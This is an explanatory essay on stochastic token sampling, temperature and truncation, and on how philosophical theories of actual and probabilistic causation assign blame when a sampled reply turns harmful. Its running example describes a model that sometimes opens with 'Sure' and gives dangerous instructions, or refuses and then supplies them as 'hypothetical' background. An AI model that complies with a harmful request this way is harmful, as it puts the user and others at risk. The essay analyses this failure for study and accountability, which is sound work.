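# Stochastic token sampling as a cause of harmful language-model outputs

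## How does a language model choose its words, and where does chance enter?

A language model is a neural network that estimates, from the text so far, how likely each possible next piece of text is. These pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. To write a reply, the software around the network usually picks one token at random in proportion to those likelihoods, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This procedure is called stochastic token sampling, and each random pick is called a draw. Because of the draws, a model can refuse a request on one run and give dangerous help with the same request on the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) found such changes for 18 to 28 percent of 876 harmful prompts, depending on the model.

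If one of the unlucky replies harms someone, an engineer may well say that "the sampling caused it". This can mean several different things, which need different evidence. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the model chooses its words.

### One step of generation

In a simplified example, a user asks a model for dangerous instructions, and the model can begin its reply only with "I can't" or "Sure", each treated as a single token. A real model has many more possible openings and would produce "I can't" as several tokens.

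The network begins with the whole text so far: the user's request, any instructions from the company that runs the service, and whatever part of the reply already exists. It turns this text into a list of numbers, h. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the next piece of arithmetic. For every token i in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, the network has a learned list of numbers w_i and a learned constant b_i. It multiplies the two lists together entry by entry, sums the products and adds the constant:

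z_i = w_i · h + b_i

The result z_i is the token's logit, a raw score that may be positive or negative and matters only in comparison with the other logits. For example, "I can't" might have a logit of 3 and "Sure" a logit of 0. Nothing random has happened yet, because the network computes the same logits every time it runs on the same text with the same weights and under the same numerical conditions.

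A function with the name softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

T is the temperature, a number that someone chooses rather than one the network learned. With two candidates, the odds depend only on T and the gap between their logits. Here the gap is 3, so the odds of "I can't" against "Sure" are exp(3/T) to 1.

| Temperature | Odds of "I can't" against "Sure" | Probability of "Sure" |
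|---|---|---|
| 0 | no draw takes place | 0 |
| 0.5 | 403 to 1 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 20 to 1 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 4.5 to 1 | 0.18 |

High temperatures flatten the distribution and low ones sharpen it. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programmers treat zero as a special case in which the software simply takes the top token. (Outputs can still vary a little at that setting, because servers process requests in batches of changing size, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains.)

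Many systems next discard the least likely tokens. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, a customer-service agent has four possible next moves. At T = 1, it looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with 0.202, asks a clarifying question with 0.142 and denies the request with 0.019. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable candidates, so k = 3 removes the denial and rescales the other three to 0.649, 0.206 and 0.145. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of top candidates whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.95, it keeps the same three, whose probabilities total 0.981. Unlike top-k, top-p can keep more or fewer tokens depending on the shape of the distribution. A fixed k can let in gibberish when one token dominates and exclude good candidates when many are about equally likely. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, gives this as the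 reason top-p was invented.

Truncation can greatly change the probability of a rare harmful opening. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the threshold p between 0.9 and 0.95. In the two-candidate example at T = 1, "I can't" alone has a probability of 0.953. A threshold of 0.95 would therefore remove "Sure", while a threshold of 0.96 would leave its probability at 0.047. The rest of the example assumes no truncation.

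Each token can be pictured as a stretch of the line from 0 to 1, as long as the token's probability. "I can't" covers the line from 0 to 0.953, and "Sure" covers the rest. The sampler, the code that picks the token, draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and returns the token whose stretch contains u. For example, it returns "I can't" if u is 0.60 and "Sure" if u is 0.97.

Finally, the software appends the chosen token to the text, and the network computes new logits from the longer text, so one draw can affect all the later ones. After "Sure", the network scores every later token as a continuation of a reply that begins by agreeing to help. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the stakes are higher still when the model is an agent, a system whose output a program reads as commands. In an agent, a few different tokens can turn an order lookup into an escalation, and the result affects everything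 the agent does afterwards. Many current models also use this loop to produce reasoning text before they answer, so a reply of a few hundred visible words may depend on thousands of draws, many of which the user never sees.

Language models sample tokens mostly because always taking the top one, though simpler, tends to give worse results. It can make text repetitive, and *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that models perform worse when they must produce tokens deterministically. Sampling is therefore a design decision with a benefit, which will matter in assigning blame for harmful outputs.

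### Where the random numbers come from

In nearly all systems, the u in the example comes from a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that holds an internal state, computes the next number from that state by fixed rules, and updates the state. Its output passes statistical tests for randomness but involves no chance, because the starting number, or seed, sets the initial state and so determines every number that follows. Hydari and Iqbal provide a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, gives both the same prompt and seed, and samples from each at a temperature of 0.8. On an ordinary processor with matching software, both copies should produce the same text, token for token.

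Hydari and Iqbal give two correct descriptions of the same draw. If the generator's state is unspecified, the reply is a sample from a probability distribution. If the state is fixed, along with the weights, the text, the sampler and the numerical conditions, the reply is a deterministic function of its inputs. The 0.047 for "Sure" describes how often u lands above 0.953 across the many seeds a server might have started from, not physical randomness in the machine.

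In practice, people treat the stream of random numbers as chance because nobody looks at it. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, the service picks a random seed unless the developer supplies one. OpenAI has marked the seed setting as deprecated in its developer reference, *Create chat completion*, and promises only a best effort at repeatability where the setting still works. Cohere, a smaller provider, still offers a seed but warns that model updates may invalidate it. Keeping a record would take little storage. Chatzi and colleagues store the generator's state at each token, which takes 16 integers in the common software library PyTorch. But an ordinary user who receives a harmful reply has no access to the seed used to generate it, and the provider may not have kept it.

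### From the first word to the harm

The example needs one more stipulation. Suppose that at T = 1 a reply that opens with "Sure" goes on to give the dangerous instructions with probability 0.9, and that a reply that opens with "I can't" nevertheless ends up giving them with probability 0.01, say because the model refuses and then offers "general background" that contains them. "Harm" here means the harmful output itself. Whether anyone acts on it is a further matter. The harm rate, the probability that this request leads to a harmful output under these settings, is then

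0.047 × 0.9 + 0.953 × 0.01 ≈ 0.052

or roughly one reply in nineteen. (How often real models fail in this way is a matter for measurement; these numbers are only for illustration.)

About 82 percent of the harmful replies open with "Sure" and the other 18 percent with a refusal, which limits how much a change to the first draw alone could reduce harm. If the software took the top token for the opening and then sampled at T = 1, no reply would open with "Sure", but the harm rate would still be 0.01. With T = 0.5 for the opening alone, it would be about 0.012.

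### Four things "sampling caused it" can mean

Suppose the random number generator produced 0.97, the reply opened with "Sure", and the dangerous instructions followed. Chatzi and colleagues write the token at step i as f(D_i, U_i), where f is the sampler, D_i is the distribution over tokens, and U_i is the random noise. This notation separates three things that casual remarks about sampling treat as one. The human decision to sample at a given setting is a fourth.

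Someone who says that sampling caused a harmful output may mean that a particular token caused it. For example, the reply began with "Sure" instead of "I can't", which raised the probability of harm from 0.01 to 0.9. This is the most natural reading, and the one supported by the largest effects.

Someone may mean the random number, 0.97. The number has no connection with danger or refusal. It led to "Sure" only because the code put "Sure" at the top end of the line. If the code had put the same two probabilities in the opposite order, "Sure" would have covered 0 to 0.047, and 0.97 would have produced a refusal. Any claim about the number is therefore also a claim about a particular sampler.

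A third speaker may be complaining about the decision to sample at T = 1 rather than at a different temperature. At T = 0.5, for example, "Sure" would have been about 19 times rarer. Who makes this decision depends on the model. OpenAI's reference lists a temperature between 0 and 2 that developers can set, though support varies by model. For some other models, the provider decides. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, requests to Claude Opus 4.7 and later models fail with an error if they set temperature, top-k or top-p to a value other than the default. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* warns that Google's servers ignore such values for that model, and Moonshot AI does not let developers change the temperature on one of its Kimi models. A developer who builds a product on these models can hardly be at fault for the temperature.

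The complaint may instead be that the model gave "Sure" a one-in-twenty chance in response to this request. In that case, the random draw is almost incidental, and the problem lies in training or in a prompt that someone designed to make the model comply. Better training might have widened the gap between the logits from 3 to 10, and "Sure" would then have come up about once in 22,000 draws at the same temperature.

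The temperature and the distribution are harder to separate than the other pairs. The softmax formula contains only the ratio z_i/T, so for this one draw, halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every logit. A gap of 3 at T = 0.5 and a gap of 6 at T = 1 both give "Sure" a probability of 0.0025. An investigator who only counts harmful replies therefore cannot tell whether they came from a well-trained model at a high temperature or a badly trained model at a low one, and needs to know the settings as well.

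### Actual causes and general tendencies

The word "caused" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) opens by contrasting "The drought caused the famine" with "Drowsy driving causes crashes". The first sentence describes an actual cause, an event that brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion. The second describes a general cause, a kind of event that tends to bring about a kind of outcome, and it can be true even if some particular drowsy driver crashed because of a burst tire. Philosophers often call actual causation "token causation", but that term is confusing here because their "token" means a single occurrence, not a unit of text.

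The example's arithmetic shows that opening with "Sure" tends to lead to harm, and that sampling at T = 1 tends to produce more harm than sampling at T = 0.5. These claims fit the central idea of probabilistic theories of causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* states as the idea that causes change the probabilities of their effects. The entry rightly treats actual causation in a separate section. In the example, 18 percent of harmful replies open with "I can't". That opening generally lowers the probability of harm to 0.01, but in any one of these replies, the "general background" followed the refusal and the harm happened anyway. The general tendency doesn't establish what part the opening played in that reply. The philosopher Ellery Eells even argued in 1991, in a passage that Christopher Hitchcock's *The Mishap at Reichenbach Fall* quotes and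 examines, that very little about single cases follows from probabilistic claims about kinds.

People who investigate an accident, or who sue over one, usually want the actual cause. Engineers who test a model before release usually measure the tendency. The example leaves three questions open between them:

1. Can the draw that came out as "Sure" be an actual cause of the harm, even though a refusal was far more likely and would itself have left some risk?
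2. If an investigator holds the random numbers fixed, what can she then conclude about what would have happened with another prompt, a lower temperature or a safer model?
3. When a model produces a harmful reply that it would give once in twenty tries, or once in a million, is the model defective or was the user unlucky?

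## Can a random draw be an actual cause of a harmful output?

Most people looking for the cause of an accident start with the but-for test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. In the running example, the reply opened with "Sure" and the dangerous instructions followed. If the sampler had drawn "I can't" instead, the user would almost certainly not have received them. But one refusal in a hundred leads to the instructions anyway. The draw therefore fails the test, which requires that the instructions would not have appeared, not just that they probably would not have.

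Every other candidate cause also fails this test. With a random number of 0.60, a temperature of 0.5 or a wider gap between the logits, the harm rate would still have been at least 0.01. A test that finds no cause for the harm is too strict, and the problem also arises outside language models. *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* (Fenton-Glynn, 2016) gives the example of an unstable atom that decays soon after someone bombards it with neutrons. The bombardment made the decay more likely, and it seems reasonable to call it a cause, even though the atom might have decayed without it.

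One way to repair the test is to specify enough facts to determine what would have happened. Another is to keep the element of chance and compare probabilities.

### Filling in the missing facts

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2001) describe a situation by a set of variables, some inside the model and some outside it. Each inside variable has an equation that gives its value from the other variables. The outside variables have no equations; the analyst takes their values as given, and a complete list of those values is a context. In the models that matter here, the context and the equations together determine the value of every variable.

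A small model of the example has two inside variables:

- X, the opening, is "Sure" if u1 is above 0.953 and "I can't" otherwise.
- H, harm, is 1 or 0, depending on X and u2.

Here u1 is the first random number and u2 stands for all the later ones. Both are outside the causal model, as are the prompt, the weights and the temperature.

On Halpern and Pearl's definition, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome in a given context if it meets three conditions:

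- **AC1.** X had the value x, and the outcome occurred.
- **AC2.** The analyst can sort the inside variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and can find another value x' for X and some values w for W, such that (a) the outcome disappears if X is x' and W is w, and (b) the outcome remains if X is x and W is w, even if the analyst also returns any of the variables in Z to their actual values.
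- **AC3.** No part of X = x meets the first two conditions by itself. This matters only when the proposed cause combines several events.

AC2 is a but-for test that lets us hold some circumstances fixed. Fenton-Glynn's gangster example shows why this is useful. Don Corleone orders Sonny to shoot a police chief. Don Barzini, who knows nothing of this, orders Turk to do the same. Sonny arrives first and kills the chief, so Turk never shoots. Corleone's order clearly caused the death, but it fails the but-for test, because without it Turk would have killed the chief.

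Under AC2, the analyst may put Turk's shot in W and hold it at its actual value, "no shot". The chief then lives if Corleone gives no order, which satisfies part (a). Barzini's order fails part (b) because no complete process ran from it to the death. To make the death depend on that order, the analyst has to suppose that Sonny does not shoot. But if she then resets Turk's shot to "no shot", the chief survives even though Barzini gave his order.

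The draw of "Sure" meets the definition more easily. The opening was "Sure" and the harm occurred, so AC1 holds. For AC2, W can be empty, so the analyst replaces "Sure" with "I can't" and leaves u2 unchanged. (The next section discusses what it means to keep the later random numbers after changing the opening.) Since u2 had a definite value, even if nobody recorded it, there is a definite answer to whether harm would have followed. For about 99 in 100 values of u2, no harm would have followed, and "Sure" is an actual cause. For the rest, a refusal would have led to the instructions by another route. As in the gangster story, "Sure" would still be a cause in a causal model detailed enough to include the unused route.

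Whether the random number counts as a cause depends on how the analyst models the machine. On this definition only inside variables can be causes, and the model above puts u1 outside, so its value of 0.97 cannot be a cause. Without changing the machine, the analyst could just as well bring the number inside as a variable R, with an equation that computes it from the seed. Then R = 0.97 counts as a cause, because R = 0.60 would have produced a refusal.

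Halpern and Pearl write that choosing a causal model involves many nontrivial decisions. Their example is oxygen, which someone investigating a forest fire would normally take for granted but might want to include for a fire on Mount Everest. They describe outside variables as having values that are simply given and that the modeler does not control, which suggests a rule of thumb. The decay of an atom fits this description, but a pseudorandom generator fits it only for someone without the seed. An engineer who has the seed can change the random number and run the language model again, so she has good reason to treat the number as an inside variable.

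The definition also needs a small amendment to handle variables with many possible values, such as numbers and temperatures. Fenton-Glynn imagines a doctor who gives a patient two doses of a medicine when one would have been enough. Giving two doses rather than none caused the recovery, but giving two rather than one did not. Under the original definition, the two doses simply count as a cause, because AC2 requires only that some alternative value would have removed the outcome. The amended definition requires the speaker to specify the alternative.

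With that in place, 0.97 rather than 0.60 caused the harm, but 0.97 rather than 0.98 did not. If the temperature goes inside the model as well, the results are more interesting. At T = 0.5, "Sure" would have covered only the stretch above 0.9975, so 0.97 would have given a refusal. At T = 0.9, it would have covered everything above 0.966, and 0.97 would have given "Sure" again. With the number held at 0.97, sampling at 1 rather than 0.5 was therefore a cause of this harm, and sampling at 1 rather than 0.9 was not. An operator accused of running the model slightly too hot could answer that a slight reduction would not have helped this user. (AC2 itself is looser, since it lets the analyst give the variables in W values they did not have. If she sets the number to 0.96, T = 1 gives "Sure" and T = 0.9 gives a refusal, so 1 rather than 0.9 passes as a cause too. A later version of Halpern's definition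 allows only actual values and so rules this out.)

### Leaving the chance in

The alternative is based on the idea that a cause makes its effect more probable. In its simplest form, C causes E if both happen and P(E | C) is greater than P(E | not C). Glynn (2011) calls this version "hopeless" in *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation*. One problem is that a falling barometer makes a storm more probable without causing it. A worse problem is that the relation is symmetric, so if C makes E more probable, E also makes C more probable. In the running example, the probability that a reply opens with "Sure" is 0.82 if the reply is harmful and 0.005 if it is harmless, so the harm would count as a cause of the draw that came before it.

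In 1970, Patrick Suppes dealt with both problems by requiring that a cause precede its effect and that nothing before the cause explain the correlation. The second requirement matters in a log of replies to many different prompts, where "Sure" and harm will be correlated partly because manipulative prompts produce both. This cannot happen among replies to a single prompt. The random number is unrelated to the prompt or anything else that affects harm, so sampling the first token is in effect a randomized trial. The difference between 0.9 and 0.01 is therefore due to the opening, not to anything before it.

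Holding the past fixed also helps explain how an event can make an outcome more likely when events of its kind usually make it less likely. Glynn retells the story of a golfer whose badly sliced shot hits a tree and bounces into the hole. Hitting a tree usually hurts a golfer's chances, but once the ball was flying wide, hitting the tree improved them. For a language model, the relevant past is easy to state because it is the text so far.

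In his 1991 book, Ellery Eells proposed that an outcome happens because of an earlier event if the outcome's probability rises when the event occurs and stays high until the outcome occurs. In the example, the probability of harm rises from 0.052 before the first draw to 0.9 after it. In the ordinary case it stays high as the model begins to comply, so on Eells's account the harm happens because of the draw.

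In a 1986 postscript to his paper on causation, David Lewis preferred to ask what the chance of the effect would have been without the event. As Glynn reports the view, the effect depends on the event if the effect's chance would have been lower by a large factor without it. Here the factor is 90. Lewis also counted an event as a cause if a chain of such steps links it to the effect, for example if it raised the chance of something that raised the chance of the effect. His wording has an advantage when the random numbers come from a seed. Given the seed, "I can't" had probability zero, and a probability conditional on something with probability zero is normally undefined, but we can still say what the chance of harm would have been after "I can't".

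All these accounts require a choice of what to compare the event with. In Glynn's example, a patient recovers with probability 0.9 after a high dose of a drug, 0.4 after a low dose and 0.1 after none, and the doctor is equally likely to choose each. The doctor gives a low dose and the patient recovers. The chance of recovery was lower than the average for the other two options, which is 0.5, but the dose seems to have helped. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of openings, and an intermediate one such as "Here is some background" could be like the low dose. It would be riskier than a refusal and safer than "Sure", so whether it raised the chance of harm would depend on what it was compared with.

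Fenton-Glynn shows a deeper problem with probability raising by making his gangsters less reliable. Sonny now obeys with probability 0.9 and hits half the time. If Sonny does not shoot, Turk shoots with probability 0.9 and hits with probability 0.9. If Sonny shoots and misses, bodyguards hurry the chief away before Turk can shoot. With Corleone's order, the chance that the chief dies is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.531. Without it, the chance would have been 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Sonny shoots and kills the chief. Corleone's order therefore caused the death despite making it less likely, while Barzini's order raised the chance of death from 0.45 to 0.531 but did not cause it.

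Fenton-Glynn's solution is to keep the structure of Halpern and Pearl's definition and to put a comparison of probabilities where they have a change in the outcome. X = x rather than x' is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred and there is some division into Z and W, and some setting w, such that

P(outcome | do(X = x, W = w, Z' = actual values)) > P(outcome | do(X = x', W = w))

for every selection Z' of variables from Z, including the empty one. The "do" means that someone sets the variables from outside rather than merely observing them. Holding Turk's shot at "no shot" gives 0.45 with Corleone's order and 0 without it, so the order is a cause. Barzini's order fails because restoring the fact that Turk did not shoot removes its entire contribution. For "Sure" rather than "I can't", the comparison is 0.9 against 0.01 with nothing held fixed, and "Sure" is a cause.

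### Settling for "might"

A third position holds that some questions about what would have happened have no single answer. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, describes a patient who dies untreated of a condition from which treated patients sometimes recover. A Halpern-Pearl model has to include some hidden fact that settles whether this patient would have recovered with treatment. Beckers instead lets an equation return a set of possible values, so the treated patient might or might not have recovered.

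*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) then weakens the but-for test to match. An outcome depends on an event if the outcome might have been different had the event been different. To handle backup causes such as Turk, Beckers lets the analyst simplify the model by deleting certain links between variables, under rules that preserve every existing dependence. An event is an actual cause if the outcome depends on it in at least one permitted simplification. The draw of "Sure" qualifies without any simplification, because the harm might not have happened after "I can't", even given the 1 percent that made the draw fail the strict test.

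The drawback is that "might" is very easy to satisfy. Suppose the causal model includes the temperature. Had the operator sampled at T = 2, "Sure" would have been almost four times as likely, but the reply might still have opened with a refusal and done no harm. The choice of T = 1 therefore counts as a cause of the harm even when the only alternative was more dangerous. Beckers leaves probabilities to future work, but the account seems to need them for sampled text, because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability.

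The original motive for the account is also weaker here than in medicine. No doctor can identify the hidden fact that would have decided whether the patient recovered, but part of the hidden fact that decides a sampler's output is the random draw, 0.97, which software can store.

### "I can't, but hypothetically"

The accounts agree about "Sure" in the ordinary case, so we need another case to distinguish them. Suppose the reply opened with "I can't", continued with "but hypothetically", and gave the instructions. Suppose also that the model adds "but hypothetically" to 2 percent of its refusals, that half of those replies contain the instructions, and that no other refusal does. The probability that a refusal contains the instructions is then 0.01, as in the running example. The phrase never appears after "Sure", because there is no refusal to soften.

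The opening "I can't" cut the chance of harm from 0.052 to 0.01, so it is not a cause on Suppes's and Eells's accounts. On those accounts, the cause is the next words, "but hypothetically", which raised the chance from 0.01 to 0.5. On Lewis's account, the refusal did cause the harm, because a chain of dependence connects the two. The reply would not have included "but hypothetically" without "I can't", and having begun with a refusal, it would not have given instructions without "but hypothetically". Each link in the chain raises the chance of the next event by a large factor.

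Fenton-Glynn's definition gives the same result, because the case has the same structure as the unreliable gangsters example. The refusal corresponds to Sonny, a poor shot who keeps a better one away. If the analyst holds fixed that the model did not simply comply, the chance of harm is 0.01 after "I can't" and 0 after "Sure". The refusal is also a cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition, for the same reason. It is a cause under Beckers's definition too, but for the weaker reason that one in ten replies that open with "Sure" does no harm.

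Calling the refusal a cause of harm is defensible as a description of how this reply came to contain what it did, though it sounds odd, partly because "cause" so often means "fault". It would be terrible advice if taken to mean that the model should refuse less often, since that would replace a 0.01 chance of a harmful reply with a 0.9 chance. For most purposes "but hypothetically" is the better event to name, because it is a cause on every account and removing it would have made the reply safe. The verdict on the refusal also depends on the model writing "Sure, hypothetically" less readily than "I can't, but hypothetically", which can be checked. If it wrote both equally readily, the first link in the causal chain would not hold.

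### An agreement that comes to nothing

In another reply, the model opens with "Sure" but refuses a sentence later: "actually, I can't help with that". It then offers some general background, which contains the instructions. Suppose that after this refusal the chance of harm is 0.01, the same as after an immediate refusal. Philosophers say that a process like the one "Sure" began has fizzled. "Sure" made harm 90 times as likely, and harm followed, but "Sure" seems to have played no part in causing it.

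Lewis's test gives the wrong answer because it compares chances immediately after the draw and leaves out what happened next. Eells's account does better because it considers that the probability rose to 0.9 but did not stay there. Fenton-Glynn's definition also implies that the draw was not a cause, since the chance of harm is 0.01 with either opening once the analyst restores the fact that the model backed out. Fenton-Glynn uses cases of fizzling to argue against a rival extension of Halpern and Pearl's definition that Twardy and Korb set out in *Actual Causation by Probabilistic Active Paths* (2011).

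This result depends on the two figures being exactly equal, and in a real model they would not be, because "Sure" is still in the text that the network reads after the model backs out. If the chance of harm were 0.011 with "Sure" in the text and 0.010 without it, "Sure" would again be a cause, since Fenton-Glynn's inequality sets no minimum size for the increase. Beckers's account is even more fragile, because it can rule out the draw as a cause only if the later text depends on the backing out and not also on the opening. In a language model, every earlier token is an input to every later draw, so almost any token before the harm will count as a cause.

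Yes-or-no definitions of causation have a limitation when applied to generated text. The philosophers' examples have a handful of events, and many pairs of those events are unconnected. A thousand-token reply has nearly half a million pairs of earlier and later tokens, and hardly any are perfectly independent.

### Degrees of causing

A score can show that an influence is tiny. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) propose one, called probabilistic causal impact, in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*. Their main example is a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects women outright. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test, because a man with her credit would have failed the check and a woman with good credit would have been rejected without one. If the analyst holds fixed the fact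 that Alice did not fail a check, changing her gender would change the outcome, but changing her credit would not. Urbaniak and colleagues take this step from the later version of Halpern's definition and call the variables held at their actual values witnesses.

To compute the score for a candidate cause, the software repeats these steps many times:

1. It draws values for all the random noise in the model.
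2. It selects a set of suspects that includes the candidate, and a set of witnesses to hold at their actual values.
3. It runs the model with the suspects at their actual values, and again with alternative values, using the same noise and the same witnesses both times.
4. It scores 1 if the outcome occurs in the first run and not in the second, and 0 otherwise.

The result is the average, scaled by how often the selection includes the candidate. In a version of the bank example where the bank sometimes checks women and sometimes skips men, Alice's gender scores 0.263 and her credit scores 0.199. Judea Pearl's older measure, the probability of necessity and sufficiency, does not use witnesses and ranks the two in the wrong order, giving gender 0.045 and credit 0.180.

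With the opening as the only suspect and no witnesses, the score for drawing "Sure" is the probability that, under the same later noise, harm follows "Sure" and does not follow "I can't". This probability is about 0.89. The refusal that led to harm through "but hypothetically" scores at most 0.01, which seems about right.

The result is less satisfactory for the fizzled agreement, where the model says "Sure" and then backs out. Suppose the analyst uses one witness, whether the general background contained the instructions, and holds it fixed in half the runs. "Sure" then scores about 0.89 in an ordinary harmful reply and about 0.45 in the fizzled one. The 0.45 comes from the runs where the witness isn't held fixed, so it reflects the analyst's choice of weights more than anything in the reply. Urbaniak and colleagues defend such scores. They think a cause that never acted should keep some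 responsibility, though less than the active cause, because it might have acted. That is reasonable for Alice's credit, which the bank might have checked, but harder to accept when an investigator can see from the transcript that the model backed out.

### Does chance explain anything?

Someone could accept all this and still object that saying the sampler drew "Sure" by chance doesn't explain why it did. The philosopher Carl Hempel's work in the 1960s supports this objection. He held that to explain an event by statistical laws, one must show that it was highly probable, so that a person who knew the facts would have expected it. "Sure" had a probability of 0.047, so by this standard we can explain the model's refusals but not the times it complies.

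The same computation produces a model's probable and improbable outputs, so it is hard to believe that it explains only the probable ones. Richard Jeffrey argued in 1969 that someone who understands a chance process understands its improbable results in the same way as its probable ones. Wesley Salmon replaced the requirement of high probability with one of relevance, so that an explanation lists the factors that changed the event's probability, whether or not they made the event likely. The standard example is paresis, a late complication of syphilis. Only a minority of untreated patients develop it, but untreated syphilis explains it because nobody else develops it. Similarly, a manipulative prompt can explain a harmful reply that it produces one time in twenty, if a prompt without the manipulation would almost never have produced it.

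In 1978, Peter Railton required more of a full explanation. It must derive the exact chance of the event from laws and an account of the mechanism, then add separately that the event happened. His example was the decay of a uranium nucleus. A sampler fits this scheme better than most natural processes do, because anyone with the weights can compute the 0.047 chance and follow every step that led to it.

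Lewis held that to explain an event is to say something about its causal history, and that chance events have causal histories too. On his view, we can explain why the reply opened with "Sure" by citing the prompt, the logits and the temperature, but we cannot explain why it opened with "Sure" rather than "I can't", because the history before the draw would have been the same in either case.

That last step is false for a pseudorandom sampler. The histories differ in the generator's state, and anyone who has kept that state can say that the reply opened with "Sure" because 0.97 is greater than 0.953. This explanation is correct but nearly useless, since it doesn't show how to prevent the next harmful reply.

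The objection also conflates explaining the draw with explaining the harm. Even if the draw came from a radioactive source and nothing explained why it produced one token rather than another, the harm would still have a contrastive explanation. The histories of the harmful and harmless outcomes differ, and the user received instructions rather than a harmless reply largely because the reply opened with "Sure".

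### Which candidates count

The four candidates were the token, the random number, the decision to sample at T = 1, and the distribution that gave "Sure" a one-in-twenty chance. The table gives the verdicts for the ordinary case, in which the language model opened with "Sure" and went on to comply. It assumes that the analyst's causal model includes all four. The distribution is compared with that of a language model whose logits differ by 10 instead of 3.

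| Account | The token "Sure" | The number 0.97 | Sampling at T = 1 | The distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict but-for test | no | no | no | no |
| Halpern and Pearl | yes | yes, but not if left outside the model | yes rather than 0.5; no rather than 0.9 if the number stays at 0.97 | yes |
| Eells | yes | yes | doubtful, as harm is still only 5 percent likely | doubtful, for the same reason |
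| Lewis | yes | yes | yes rather than 0.5, no rather than 0.9 | yes |
| Fenton-Glynn | yes | yes | yes rather than 0.5 or 0.9 | yes |
| Beckers | yes | yes | yes, even rather than 2 | yes |
| Urbaniak and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.04 (rather than 0.5) | 0.04 |

The number never does better than the token, since it had no effect except through "Sure". (Its score of 0.85 assumes that the alternative numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It is a little lower than the token's because some of those numbers also produce "Sure".)

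The definitions disagree mainly in the temperature column. Lowering T from 1 to 0.9 would have reduced the harm rate from 0.052 to 0.041, so sampling at 1 rather than 0.9 is a cause under Fenton-Glynn's definition. It is not a cause under Halpern and Pearl's if the analyst holds the random number at 0.97, because that number would have produced "Sure" at either temperature. The score for sampling at 1 rather than 0.5 is only 0.04 because Urbaniak and colleagues average over all the random numbers the server might have used, and for most of them the temperature would have made no difference. With the number the server did use, T = 0.5 would have produced a refusal instead of "Sure". An operator's share in a particular harm therefore depends on whether the investigator may use the actual random number or has to treat it as unknown.

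## What does fixing the random numbers say about what would have happened?

An investigator who knows the random number behind a harmful reply can run the model again with the same number but a lower temperature or a different prompt. The new reply doesn't directly show what would have happened, because it also depends on the code that turns a random number into a token. Programmers could have written that code in many ways without changing how often the model gives any particular reply.

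### One answer to every "what if"

Chatzi and colleagues treat text generation as a structural causal model, a set of equations of the kind that Halpern and Pearl use, with the random noise as the outside variables. The equation for the token at step i combines the sampler f, the distribution D_i and the noise U_i:

T_i = f(D_i, U_i)

All the randomness is in the noise terms U_1, U_2 and so on. Once these have values, the equations determine the reply. An investigator can change the prompt, the temperature or a token in the middle of the reply, keep the same noise values and solve the equations again to get exactly one new reply. This is the fixed-noise counterfactual. Resampling instead runs the changed model with fresh random numbers and produces one of the many replies it might give.

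The equation doesn't say what f is. Chatzi and colleagues use the Gumbel-max sampler, which Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, had proposed for medical questions, such as whether a patient who died would have lived under a different treatment policy. It gives every token in the vocabulary its own noise value and picks the token with the highest total:

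T_i = argmax over t of (log D_i,t + U_i,t)

The noise values come from the Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. A program can produce one by drawing a random number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log u). With this noise, a Gumbel-max sampler chooses each token with exactly its softmax probability, so nobody could tell it from any other sampler by collecting replies.

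In the running example, the logit of "I can't" is 3 higher than that of "Sure". Suppose the noise for "Sure" is 3.4 higher than the noise for "I can't". At T = 1, "Sure" then has the higher total by 0.4, so the model samples it. At T = 0.9, the gap between the scaled logits grows to 3.33, and the model still samples "Sure". At T = 0.5, the gap grows to 6, and the reply opens with a refusal.

### Replaying a reply with one thing changed

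To replay a reply, Chatzi and colleagues recreate the noise from the saved states of the random number generator:

1. While the model writes the original reply, save the generator's state at each step.
2. Copy the original reply up to the point of the change, and make the change.
3. At each later step, run the network on the new text, load the state saved for that step, recreate the noise, and add the token with the highest total.
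4. Stop when the model produces its end-of-reply token.

They tried this on a short story about a sea captain named Lyra, written by Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With new random numbers, the wording departed from the original after a few tokens. With the original random numbers, the next sentence and the start of the one after it were identical to the original, and then the plots diverged. By the end, Lyra has lost the love of her crew and her family, while Maeve is reunited with her lost love. When they instead deleted "trusty" from the description of the ship, only the last few words of the story changed.

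Changing the captain's name changed the story's ending, although a captain's name should have no bearing on whether a story ends happily. Both runs used the same noise, so the different ending shows that the new name shifted the model's probabilities enough to change the winning token at some step. A run with fresh noise couldn't have shown this, because its ending might have differed even with the original name.

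In a larger test, Chatzi and colleagues took replies to 2,000 questions from a collection of real chats, replaced one randomly chosen token, and regenerated what followed. They did this twice for each reply, and with two models. Turning the regenerated text into the original took fewer single edits when they kept the same random numbers than when they drew new ones. This held at every temperature they tried, and with top-p and top-k truncation.

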